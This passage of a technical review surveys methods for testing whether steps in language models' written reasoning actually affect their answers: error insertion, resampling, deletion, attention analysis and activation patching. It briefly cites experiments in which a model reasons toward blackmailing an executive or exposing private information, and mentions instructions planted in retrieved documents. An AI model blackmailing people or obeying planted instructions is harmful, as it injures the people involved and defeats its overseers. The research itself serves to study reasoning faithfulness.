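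How difficult a problem is depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often, at rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. Lanham and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, the answer depended more on the written reasoning when there were more numbers to add, and less when the model was larger. A current frontier model would therefore probably ignore or correct most errors on these benchmarks, but might follow them on problems near the limit of its ability.

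### Ignored or corrected?

Whether a continuation ignored an error or corrected it is much less certain than whether its answer is right. Jia and Mu had a judge reclassify the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, using four versions of the judge's instructions. The share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions.

The disagreement concerns cases like the second outcome for S3, in which the model reads "819,430" and then writes "So 19 bits" without comment. The judge's original instructions said to count this as a correction if the model then calculated with the right value. Stricter instructions required some sign in the text that the model had noticed the error.

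Two human annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them, but their agreed labels matched the original ones on only 76.0%. Most of the differences were in one direction. Of the 119 continuations originally labelled as corrections, the annotators read 86 as ignoring the error. The strictest definition of correction, which matched their labels best, counted 89.2% of the continuations as ignoring the error. Explicit correction was therefore probably much rarer than the 36.3% for MMLU suggests.

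When a model silently uses the right value, it may have rejected the wrong one internally, or it may never have used the written value at all. The text looks the same either way, so better labels can't show which happened.

### The True-Thinking Score

Recording only the final answer misses smaller effects, such as an edit that lowers the probability of 19 from 95% to 70%. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure the probability directly. Their True-Thinking Score (TTS) combines two comparisons, each of which forces an answer immediately after the step. Let *y* be the answer the model gives after its full trace, *s* the original step, *s*′ an altered version, *C* the earlier steps and *C*′ altered versions of them:

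necessity(*s*) = P(*y* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*, *s*′)

sufficiency(*s*) = P(*y* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*′, *s*′)

TTS(*s*) = ½ (|necessity(*s*)| + |sufficiency(*s*)|)

The necessity term measures how much the step matters when the earlier steps are intact, and the sufficiency term measures how much it matters when they contain errors. The sufficiency term can reveal a step that the model would use if the earlier text didn't already supply the same information. Because the score uses absolute values, a harmful step can score as highly as a helpful one.

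The researchers alter a step by adding a random nonzero integer from −3 to 3 to its numbers, or delete the step if it has no numbers. Suppose changing S5 from "So 19 bits" to "So 21 bits" lowers the probability of 19 from 0.95 to 0.35 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.80 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.60 + 0.70) = 0.65.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer. For several 2026 models, they set the cutoff at a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. They describe scores in most detail for an older model, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 6.4% of its steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

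A step can score low even if the model used it. Editing would change S3 to something like "It is 419,433", which still has 19 bits, so the probability of 19 would barely change even if the model calculated its answer from the number in S3. S2 ("Let me check through decimal") would also score close to zero, because forcing an answer skips the later steps that the plan leads to.

Forcing an immediate answer causes a similar difficulty early in any long trace. If the model can't yet solve the problem, the probability of its eventual answer is close to zero whatever the step contains. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average and why most low-scoring steps were calculations.

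To test the scores, Zhao and colleagues removed steps from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and prompted the model again with the remaining steps. Accuracy on MATH changed little when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The scores therefore identify many steps that the model doesn't need once the trace is finished. But the highest-scoring steps probably include those that state the answer, like S5 and S7, and removing those would lower accuracy even if the scores were uninformative about the other steps.

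The researchers also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces from which they had removed half the steps. The average length of its reasoning on MATH fell by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but that is roughly the share that remained. On GSM8K, the reasoning became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

### Why studies disagree

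*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports some of the highest and lowest rates for current models. For each trace, the researchers deleted one sentence, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer. Step necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. The paper covers 16 models, including these:

| Model | GSM8K | Film reviews, positive or negative |
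|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 92.5% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 91.3% | 39.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | not tested |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 16.5% |

The paper attributes the high rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and concludes that such training makes models depend on their steps. There are good reasons to doubt this. The o4-mini figure for film reviews is hard to believe. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed at random would change its answer about half the time, but o4-mini supposedly did so after 88.3% of deletions. It also supposedly gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time when the researchers showed it the review and a single sentence of reasoning. Most likely, many replies were blank or unreadable,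 and the program counted them as changed answers.

An error of this kind had already occurred during the study. For Claude Opus on a news classification task, fixing the program that extracted answers lowered measured step necessity from 73% to 3.5%. The R1 figures for GSM8K may have a similar problem. When the two R1 models saw the question and one step, they gave their original answer only about 6% of the time, even though they could have solved the problem from the question alone.

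The division of models by training method is also partly circular. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and the paper classifies that mode as trained without reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in the tests.

A simpler explanation for the low rates is that the model could copy the answer from the sentences that remain. Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of GSM8K problems correctly without reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The paper concludes that Kimi needs the structure of the reasoning but that the specific steps are interchangeable. However, deleting S3 from the finished constructed trace would still leave "So 19 bits" and "The answer is 19" for the model to copy. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each trace because the last sentences nearly always state the answer. Kimi may have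 needed each step to write the next one, but no longer needed it once the answer was written.

The paper also argues that backup routes to the answer can't explain low necessity, because GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes, which would be absurd. But if deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of *k* routes, a rate of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 routes and doesn't require that many, and two would be enough to reduce necessity to zero.

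On GSM8K, the step necessity of the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation was 91.3%, whereas the 7-billion-parameter version followed only 5.1% of errors in the tests by Jia and Mu. The models differ in size, and some of the gap may come from faulty answer extraction, but the two tests also measure different things:

- The first test deletes a sentence, while the second replaces it with a false one. A model may be able to fill a gap but not detect a falsehood, or the reverse.
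- In the first test, the model must answer from the sentences that remain. In the second, it continues reasoning and has a chance to recover.
- The first test counts any changed answer, whereas the second starts from correct answers and counts only wrong ones.
- Jia and Mu edited the numbered solution that the R1 model writes after its thinking, not the thinking itself. If the thinking stayed in the input, the model could take the right answer from there.

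Their R1 results also come from an unusual run, in which the model solved only 38.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 85% in public results. The researchers suggest that the score may be low because the model always chose the most probable token. This one comparison is not enough to support a claim such as "errors rarely spread in reasoning models".

### Text the model would not write

The main objection to editing is that it tests a model on text the model wouldn't have written. A model that multiplies accurately would hardly ever write "It is 819,430" after S2. If it ignores or corrects the number, it may be reacting to how odd the number looks, and a more natural mistake might have misled it. Edits can also have effects that their content doesn't explain. When Jia and Mu inserted confident false statements such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" into Llama's GSM8K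 solutions, 97.7% of the continuations were empty. Llama apparently treated the statement as its final answer and stopped. Jia and Mu left these results out of their main figures.

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not. They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing, where a model might expose someone's private information. At five influential points in each trace, they inserted a sentence that might discourage the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The sentences came from four sources:

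- The researchers wrote them by hand.
- They took them from another model's traces.
- They took them from the same model's traces, but from other contexts.
- They resampled the model at that exact point and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

The first three kinds of insertion are off-policy, and their effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing were mostly close to zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Inserting the sentences at random points gave similar results.

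The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion. Each cell below gives, in order, the share of insertions that had no effect, the share the model acknowledged without changing its plan, and the share that changed the plan. The last column comes from a separate test on MATH problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7% | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5% | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7% |
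| Another model | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2% | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5% | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0% | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8% | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4% | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4% | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1% |

In the blackmail traces, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but resampled sentences changed its plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones did. A changed plan is also not necessarily a better one. In one trace, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to stop thinking about a passcode and consider whether to tell others about an executive's affair. The effects on the final decision are therefore stronger evidence for resampling than these local effects.

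The MATH results partly contradict the objection. The model ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences but 32.3% of resampled ones, and the handwritten ones changed its plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. A remark such as "Let me check that" makes sense after almost any calculation, whereas a doubt about blackmail has to address the plan being considered.

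A sentence's effect seems to depend more on how well it fits the context than on who wrote it. Sentences from the same model's other traces had little effect on its decisions. The researchers also had an AI agent write insertions using the probabilities the model gave to each token, but these still had less effect than resampled sentences. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded directly to an idea the model had just proposed.

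An experimenter could make the edit to S3 on-policy by resampling from just after S2 and keeping the rollouts in which the model gets the decimal value wrong. But if the model makes this mistake once in 200 attempts, finding 50 examples would take about 10,000 rollouts, and most of those mistakes might leave the number of bits unchanged. So handwritten edits are sometimes the only practical way to test what the model does with a particular error.

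Jia and Mu reply that models increasingly have to deal with text they didn't write, such as a false figure from a search tool, an instruction planted in a retrieved document, or faulty reasoning from another AI agent. Off-policy edits are appropriate for studying how a model handles such text. This is a good reason to run the tests, but the results still don't measure how the model uses its own steps. The edits also only loosely resemble tool outputs, which usually reach a model in a marked part of its input, while Jia and Mu put the errors into the model's own reasoning. They didn't test a model that was using tools.

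Inserting text the model didn't write (an off-policy insertion) is the relevant test for someone who plans to interrupt a model's reasoning with warnings. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports 27,568 continuations from four small open-weight models and finds that inserted statements of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong lines of reasoning. The models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was.

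### Which question each edit answers

The choice of edit depends on what the experimenter wants to know:

| Edit | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole trace with dots | Does the model need the written reasoning at all? |
| Reword the text | Does the exact wording matter, or only the meaning? |
| Cut the trace and force an answer | Has the model reached its answer by this point? |
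| Delete one sentence from a finished trace | Can the model still get the answer from the question and the other sentences? |
| Change a value and force an answer | Does the model's immediate answer depend on this value? |
| Change a value and let the model continue | Does an error here reach the answer, or does the model recover? |
| Insert a sentence from elsewhere | How does the model respond to text it didn't write? |
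| Insert a sentence resampled at that point | What would have happened if the model had thought of this itself? |

The most informative edit to S3 is to change its value to one that implies 21 bits, then let the model continue. S2 contains no value to change, so resampling suits it better.

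## Testing a step inside the model

Resampling and editing change the text of a trace, but an experimenter with access to the model's weights can leave the text alone and study how the model uses it. She can measure which sentences the model attends to, block its access to a sentence, or replace the internal values that represent a sentence. These tests take far less computation than resampling, but they often identify different steps than resampling does.

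### Attention and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every list. The numbers at a given token and layer are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the latest token into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer makes two updates. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives them as follows, apart from a rescaling step left out here:

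*a* = *h* + attention(*h* and the activations at earlier tokens)

*h*′ = *a* + MLP(*a*)

Here *h* is the token's activations before the layer and *h*′ is its activations afterwards. The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, so information can move between tokens only through attention.

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one. The weights sum to 1, and the head collects information from each token in proportion to its weight. The 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in total. When it writes "19" in S5 of the constructed trace ("So 19 bits"), some heads may put most of their weight on the number in S3 ("It is 419,430"). A large weight doesn't prove that the number affected the answer, because later layers may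 not use what the head collected.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few sentences of a trace, which they call receiver heads. Their procedure was:

1. For each head, average the attention between the tokens of every pair of sentences.
2. Score each sentence by the average attention it gets from sentences at least four places later. The gap keeps the score from simply reflecting closeness.
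3. Calculate the kurtosis of the head's scores, which is high if a few scores stand far above the rest.
4. Average the kurtosis over all traces and select the heads with the highest values, for example the top 16.
5. Rank the sentences by the average attention they get from the selected heads.

The formula for kurtosis, where *x* is a sentence's score and *m* is the mean score, is:

kurtosis = mean of (*x* − *m*)⁴ / (mean of (*x* − *m*)²)²

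A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a head gave five sentences out of 100 the same high score and the rest the same low score, its kurtosis would be about 18. If it gave half the sentences the high score, its kurtosis would be 1.

Whether a head is a receiver head is fairly stable across problems. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, although randomly chosen heads already had a correlation of 0.45. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and little to sentences that calculate. In the transcript about 66666, the sentences that received the most attention usually start a computation or state a key conclusion.

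The ranking that receiver heads give may depend more on the text than on the model that wrote it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) used receiver heads to choose sentences to delete from traces, so that the traces would be less useful for training a copy of the model. They gave 128 traces by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to a smaller model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B, and ranked the sentences using each model's own receiver heads. Before the smaller model was trained on the traces, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 on mathematics problems and 0.67 on general knowledge questions. Training raised these only to 0.78 and 0.71.

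Both models could be responding to wording that marks a sentence as important, but position could also produce some of the agreement. Because a head's weights sum to 1, a sentence late in a trace competes with more earlier sentences for attention, which lowers its score. But it is also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues describe both effects and see no reason to expect them to cancel out. They found no sign that position invalidated their results, but the four-sentence gap was their only correction for it.

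### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues then tested whether receiver heads matter for solving problems. They ablated the heads, which removes their contribution, and ran the model 16 times on each of 32 mathematics problems. For comparison, they ablated the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
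|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Removing 512, over a quarter of the model's heads, produced a statistically significant gap between the two conditions (*p* = 0.02), so receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others. But removing the comparison heads still lowered accuracy by 27 points, so most of the damage came from removing so much of the model.

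The experiment also can't show that accuracy fell because the model lost access to important sentences, since the same heads may have other functions. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that removing five selected heads from GPT-2 small, an early language model, harmed a word-copying task far more than removing random heads from the same layers. But the evidence that the selected heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (*p* = 0.078), and weaker in a larger repeat (*p* = 0.274). A similar comparison for receiver heads would need a task that involves no reasoning.

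Huang also found an error in an existing ablation program. It set part of a layer's attention output to zero after the layer had mixed the heads' contributions, so it removed a bit of every head instead of one whole head. The effects it measured were barely correlated with those from a corrected program (0.057), and the two programs' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Attention suppression

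Attention suppression tests a sentence more directly. The experimenter gives the model a finished trace, blocks all later tokens from attending to one sentence in every layer and head, and compares the model's predictions with those from a normal run. Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect on each later sentence by averaging the logarithm of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions over that sentence's tokens. Suppressing each sentence in turn produces a table of effects between pairs of sentences, with one run of the model per sentence and no rollouts.

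If the experimenter suppresses S3 in the constructed trace, the number 419,430 remains in the text but no later token can use it, so the model should be less likely to predict "19" in S5. Its prediction in S7 ("The answer is 19") would barely change, because the model can still copy the 19 from S5. Suppressing S2 ("Let me check through decimal") would probably affect the first words of S3 and little else. The method measures only direct effects, because the later text stays the same whichever step the experimenter suppresses.

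In the real transcript, the table linked sentence 12, where the model decides to check for a leading zero, to sentence 66, where it attributes the discrepancy to leading zeros. It also linked the first statement of 419,430 to the model's confirmation of that number 27 sentences later. Resampling instead singled out sentence 13, where the model turns to decimal. Each result is reasonable for what its method measures, because the model returns to the idea in sentence 12, and sentence 13 determines which calculation it does next.

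Hiding a step mostly affects the model's predictions in nearby steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied suppression to addition problems solved by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. The steps were sentences, headings and bullet points. In the final version, hiding a step changed predictions by an average of 1.42 nats in the next step, but by only 0.02 nats 11 or more steps later. Effects on the answer came mostly from steps in the last fifth of the trace. Even there, hiding a step did not, on average, make the original answer less probable, so a large effect on the predictions doesn't mean that the answer depended on the step.

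Dalton also hid a step while the model wrote a new continuation. He chose a step that uses a carried digit, such as "The hundreds place is 2 + 4 + 1 (carry)". Hiding it disrupted the relevant digit of the answer about as often as hiding a random step, but the preceding step often states the same carry. When Dalton hid both steps, the final version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when he hid a random pair.

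The pair therefore mattered, even though the second step seemed dispensable by itself. Any test that removes one step at a time, such as deletion, can miss this kind of backup. The result is tentative. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 28 problems, and hiding the pair also changed unrelated digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing.

### How far the methods agree

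Bogdan and colleagues compared their methods on the same 20 traces. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), which is 1 if two methods rank everything in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Comparison | Mean ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head scores and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
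| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head scores and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces for receiver heads and in 19 for suppression. If the scores followed a joint bell curve, two methods would put a random pair of sentences in the same order about 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.22 and about 62% at 0.34, compared with 50% by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, the top 14 by one method would include only two or three of the top 14 by the other, compared with one or two by chance.

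Bogdan and colleagues describe the receiver-head correlation of 0.22 as nominally weak to moderate, though consistent across traces. They consider the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different effects and the resampling scores are noisy. Noise lowers a correlation, but it would have to be severe to hide close agreement. For a true correlation of 0.7 to appear as 0.22, about 90% of the variation in the resampling ranks would have to be noise, assuming the receiver-head scores had none.

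The noise could be that severe if most sentences have almost no effect, because chance would then largely determine their ranking. Du and colleagues found that steps with a clear effect on the answer are relatively rare. Two methods could agree on a few such steps while their scores correlate weakly over the whole trace. Comparing only the highest-ranked sentences, with enough rollouts to measure them well, would be a better test.

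The distance between sentences could also inflate the agreement. Dalton's figures show that suppression affects nearby sentences much more than distant ones. If resampling does too, the two tables will correlate even if neither shows which of several nearby sentences matters. Restricting the comparison to pairs fewer than five sentences apart reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

All these correlations concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. They suggest that the methods detect something in common, but they don't show that receiver heads or suppression can find load-bearing steps as resampling defines them, and they are too low for either method to replace resampling. Receiver-head scores take little enough compute to help choose which sentences to resample first, but resampling only the top few would probably miss many of the steps that matter.

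### Activation patching

Suppression removes a step's information, while activation patching replaces it with information from another run. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, saves the activations at chosen tokens in one run, and inserts them at the corresponding place in the other. The later layers then use the inserted values.

To patch S3, the experimenter could first run a version of the trace that gives the decimal value as 219,430, which has 18 bits. She saves the activations for that number at, say, layer 8. She then runs the original trace up to the end of S3, inserts the saved activations at the tokens of "419,430", and lets the model continue. The text still contains the original number. If the model answers 18, it must have used the activations at S3, because nothing else in the input would lead to that answer.

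Researchers can patch a whole layer's output at a token, as in this example, or a single head's. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) moved head outputs from a small model's runs with written reasoning into runs where it answered immediately. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching a selected set together moved the predictions towards those of the runs with reasoning. So if patching one head has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use a step's information.

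### Lookup chains with a predictable answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane designed a task in which every patch implies a particular new answer. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy, which could simply mean that the patch damaged the computation. Each prompt lists facts about invented names. A constructed example with two lookups is:

- Facts: the guide of Mivel is Tasko, the rival of Tasko is Brennu, and the rival of Dorrin is Felb.
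- Question: who is the rival of the guide of Mivel?
- Reasoning: step 1 is Tasko, and the answer is Brennu.

In the altered prompt, the guide of Mivel is Dorrin, so the model writes "Dorrin" in step 1. The experimenters save the activations at that name and insert them where the model wrote "Tasko" in the original run. If the model uses the step, it should now answer Felb. The original prompt contains the fact about Dorrin's rival that the model needs to reach this answer.

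The researchers wrote 50 problems for each chain length from two to six lookups. They kept only the runs in which the model gave the right answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. They patched each stated step in turn and counted a patch as successful only if the answer changed to the predicted name.

For Qwen3-4B, patching at layer 8 succeeded in 76.9% of 851 cases. Several controls help to interpret this figure:

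- Inserting the same activations at a random place outside the step produced the predicted answer in only 8.9% to 12.5% of cases, depending on the layer.
- Patching the fact in the prompt, then letting the model write all its reasoning again, succeeded in 83% of cases. The stated steps reached about 93% of that level, although the paper puts it at 96%.
- Inserting a name from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that name in 1% to 15% of cases, so the model was rarely just repeating whatever name the experimenters inserted.
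- Patching after the model had written its answer never changed it, as expected.

Patching succeeded in 78.3% of cases at layer 4, but the effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36. By that depth, the relevant information from the step had probably already moved to the later tokens. An experimenter who tested only the upper layers would wrongly conclude that the model did not use its reasoning.

Chain length made little difference to Qwen3-4B, whose success rate stayed between 75% and 79%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's reasoning becomes more decorative as problems get harder.

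Another possible explanation is that the model uses the patched step but gets a later lookup wrong. After a patch to an early step, it has to complete several new lookups correctly to reach the predicted answer. The researchers had checked that it could solve the original chain, but not the altered one. If it got each new lookup right 85% of the time, it would complete five in a row only 44% of the time, even if it used every step. Its success rate was only 9 to 19 points higher under text editing than under patching, so the text-editing rate must also have fallen steeply with chain length. Accumulated lookup errors explain this pattern at least as well as a failure to use the written steps.

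### Why patching and text editing differ

When the researchers replaced the name in the text instead, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Among matched items, 111 changed to the predicted answer only under text editing and 14 only under patching, a gap of 11.4 points. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how often a step is load-bearing, and they advise treating its results as upper limits.

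That conclusion is sound only if patching gives the true rate, but patching can miss real dependence. Even patching the fact in the prompt failed in 17% of cases, although the model normally needs that fact to solve the problem. A success rate of 76.9% for the written steps may therefore be close to the highest rate the method can detect. The paper doesn't report a corresponding maximum for text editing.

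A text edit changes the name at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the old name in the layers below, where later tokens can attend to it. The model then has two versions of the step, and if it follows the old one, the test counts the step as unused even though the model relied on it. Patching at layer 4 leaves the old name in fewer layers but raised the success rate by only 1.4 points, so the leftover name may explain only part of the gap. The names were also up to three tokens long, and the experimenters cut the patch short when two names differed in length, which could explain some of the rest.

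Text editing may still overstate how much the model depends on a step. A model that would normally work out the answer from the prompt might follow a wrong name simply because it is visible. The gap between the two tests was largest on chains of two lookups, at 20.2 points, and only 6.6 points on chains of six. On a short chain, the model may already have worked out the answer, and a patch may be too weak to override it even when a text edit can. The data don't separate this explanation from the others. Patching all the layers up to layer 8 together would help, since the old name would no longer be available in the lower layers. Without that experiment, we can't tell which test is closer to how the model used its original step.

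### Patching results that look contradictory

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the same model. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a prompt that had no reasoning, and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. They then did the same at randomly chosen other tokens. Apart from special handling of very small drops, their index is:

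index = (reasoning drop − comparison drop) / (reasoning drop + comparison drop)

Negative values count as 0. If patching the reasoning lowered the log probability by 0.6 and patching other tokens lowered it by 0.2, the index would be 0.5. Qwen3-4B's average score across its layers was 0.0000 on 20 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge.

This doesn't contradict the 76.9%, because the "reasoning" was dataset text, including facts and evidence, that the experimenters put in the prompt. The model hadn't written it and may not have needed it. The index also can't detect a patch that makes the answer more likely. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score at one layer may only mean that the model read the reasoning at an earlier layer and stored the result elsewhere.

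Dalton's attempt to patch carried digits failed more plainly. He chose pairs of addition problems in which a different carry should change one digit of the answer, and replaced the activations at the eight tokens before the relevant calculation. The model didn't give the complete predicted answer in any of the 64 pairs. He patched layer 27 of 32. That would have been too late in the lookup task, but he had chosen the layer after trying every one on 16 other problems. The original carry also remained in the text, where the model could still read it. A simple classifier could detect the carry from the model's activations better than chance, so they contained information about the carry even though patching them didn't produce the predicted answer. Probes that predict a step's importance are limited in the same way, because they show what the activations contain but not what the model does with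 that information.

The choice of task can matter more than the choice between patching and editing. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) edited written intermediate results, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane list it among studies of activations. In one task, a model traced the variables of a short program step by step, then gave the program's output. When one value in the trace was edited, Qwen3-4B gave the output implied by the edited trace in only 22% of cases, compared with 88.2% after text edits in the lookup task. Part of the difference is that Qwen3-4B's output matched its own trace in only 48% of cases even without an edit. But the much larger Qwen3-235B matched its unedited trace in 74% of cases and followed the edits in only 17%, perhaps because it could work out the output directly from the program.

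## Whether discourse structure finds the steps that matter

Causal tests often disagree about which steps in a trace are load-bearing, so any claim that discourse structure finds those steps must specify the test. The most useful claim would be that resampling a step, so that the model writes something else in its place, tends to change the answer if the step ranks highly in an RST tree or lies on a path to the answer in a discourse graph. No published study appears to have tested this directly. The closest evidence about links between steps is a comparison of ReasoningFlow's arrows with attention suppression. Studies that measure effects on the answer have used each step's function or the plain text of the trace, but not the links between steps.

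### Arrows and suppression scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether suppression scores could predict the arrows in their graphs. They used QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B because the larger models didn't fit on their hardware. They treated the highest-scoring pairs of steps as predicted arrows.

The result depends on how high a score must be to count as a predicted arrow. A lower threshold finds more of the annotated arrows (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of the predictions are right (lower precision). Trying every threshold gives a curve of precision against recall. The researchers compared this curve with random guessing and with a rule that links each step to the one, two, three or more steps just before it.

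The constructed trace shows how well closeness alone can predict the arrows in its graph. Without the question, the graph has eight arrows among 21 possible pairs, so a random guess is right 38% of the time. Linking each step to the one before it gives six predictions, three of them right (50% precision, 38% recall). Linking each step to the previous two gives 11 predictions, five of them right (45% precision, 63% recall).

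Random guessing does far worse on long traces. QwQ-32B's AIME traces averaged 456 steps, which form about 104,000 pairs, and fewer than 1% of those pairs have an arrow. Suppression scores did better than random guessing on these traces, but not significantly better than picking the nearest steps. The same was true of QwQ-32B on science questions and of Qwen2.5-32B on both datasets. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model's internal dependencies don't reflect the discourse structure of the text.

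The paper also examines 30 pairs with extremely high suppression scores but no arrow. In 23.3% of these, the annotation had wrongly left out an arrow. In the other 76.7%, the steps were either unrelated or connected only through other steps. The paper doesn't separate these two cases, although an indirect connection would be partial agreement between the two methods.

The mismatch could come from errors in the arrows. The automatic arrows had an F1 of 0.646 against human annotation, so even a method that reproduced the human arrows perfectly would score well below 1 against the automatic ones. The annotation prompt also included a hint that an arrow's source is usually close to its destination. If the language model followed this hint in unclear cases, it would have added short arrows, which the nearest-steps rule predicts well.

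Suppression is also a weak proxy for what resampling measures. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with resampling scores, and Dalton found that its effects fade quickly with distance. Other internal measures might match the text better. In an experiment cited by Lee and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations and recovered the links between premises and conclusions in artificial logic problems. A better test of suppression would compare pairs that are the same distance apart, so that closeness couldn't explain the result.

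Even perfect agreement would not show which steps change the answer, because a graph can get every dependency right without showing where the reasoning could have gone differently. In the constructed trace, for example, S5 ("So 19 bits") depends on S3 ("It is 419,430"), yet S3 may have almost no advantage.

### A step's function and its importance

Labelling each step by its function is a simpler form of discourse analysis, and two studies have compared these labels with the steps' effects on the answer. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence of their 20 traces. Calculations made up 32.7% of the sentences, plans 15.5%, and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, 14.0%. Du and colleagues used nearly the same categories but labelled whole paragraphs. For each category, they report the share of steps that were consequential for the trace's own answer.

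| Test | Traces | Functions with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers (Bogdan) | Correct and incorrect | Calculation |
| Counterfactual importance (Bogdan) | Correct and incorrect | Planning, uncertainty |
| Consequential steps, thinking off (Du) | Correct | Uncertainty, self-checking |
| Consequential steps, thinking off (Du) | Incorrect | Stating the final answer |
| Consequential steps, thinking on (Du) | Correct | Calculation, uncertainty |
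| Consequential steps, thinking on (Du) | Incorrect | Stating the final answer |

The first two rows use the same traces, so the change between them comes from the measure alone. Forced answers miss plans whose benefit comes later. Bogdan and colleagues found the same reversal in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Plans may also score high outside mathematics, since the result was similar in the blackmail traces that Macar and colleagues studied.

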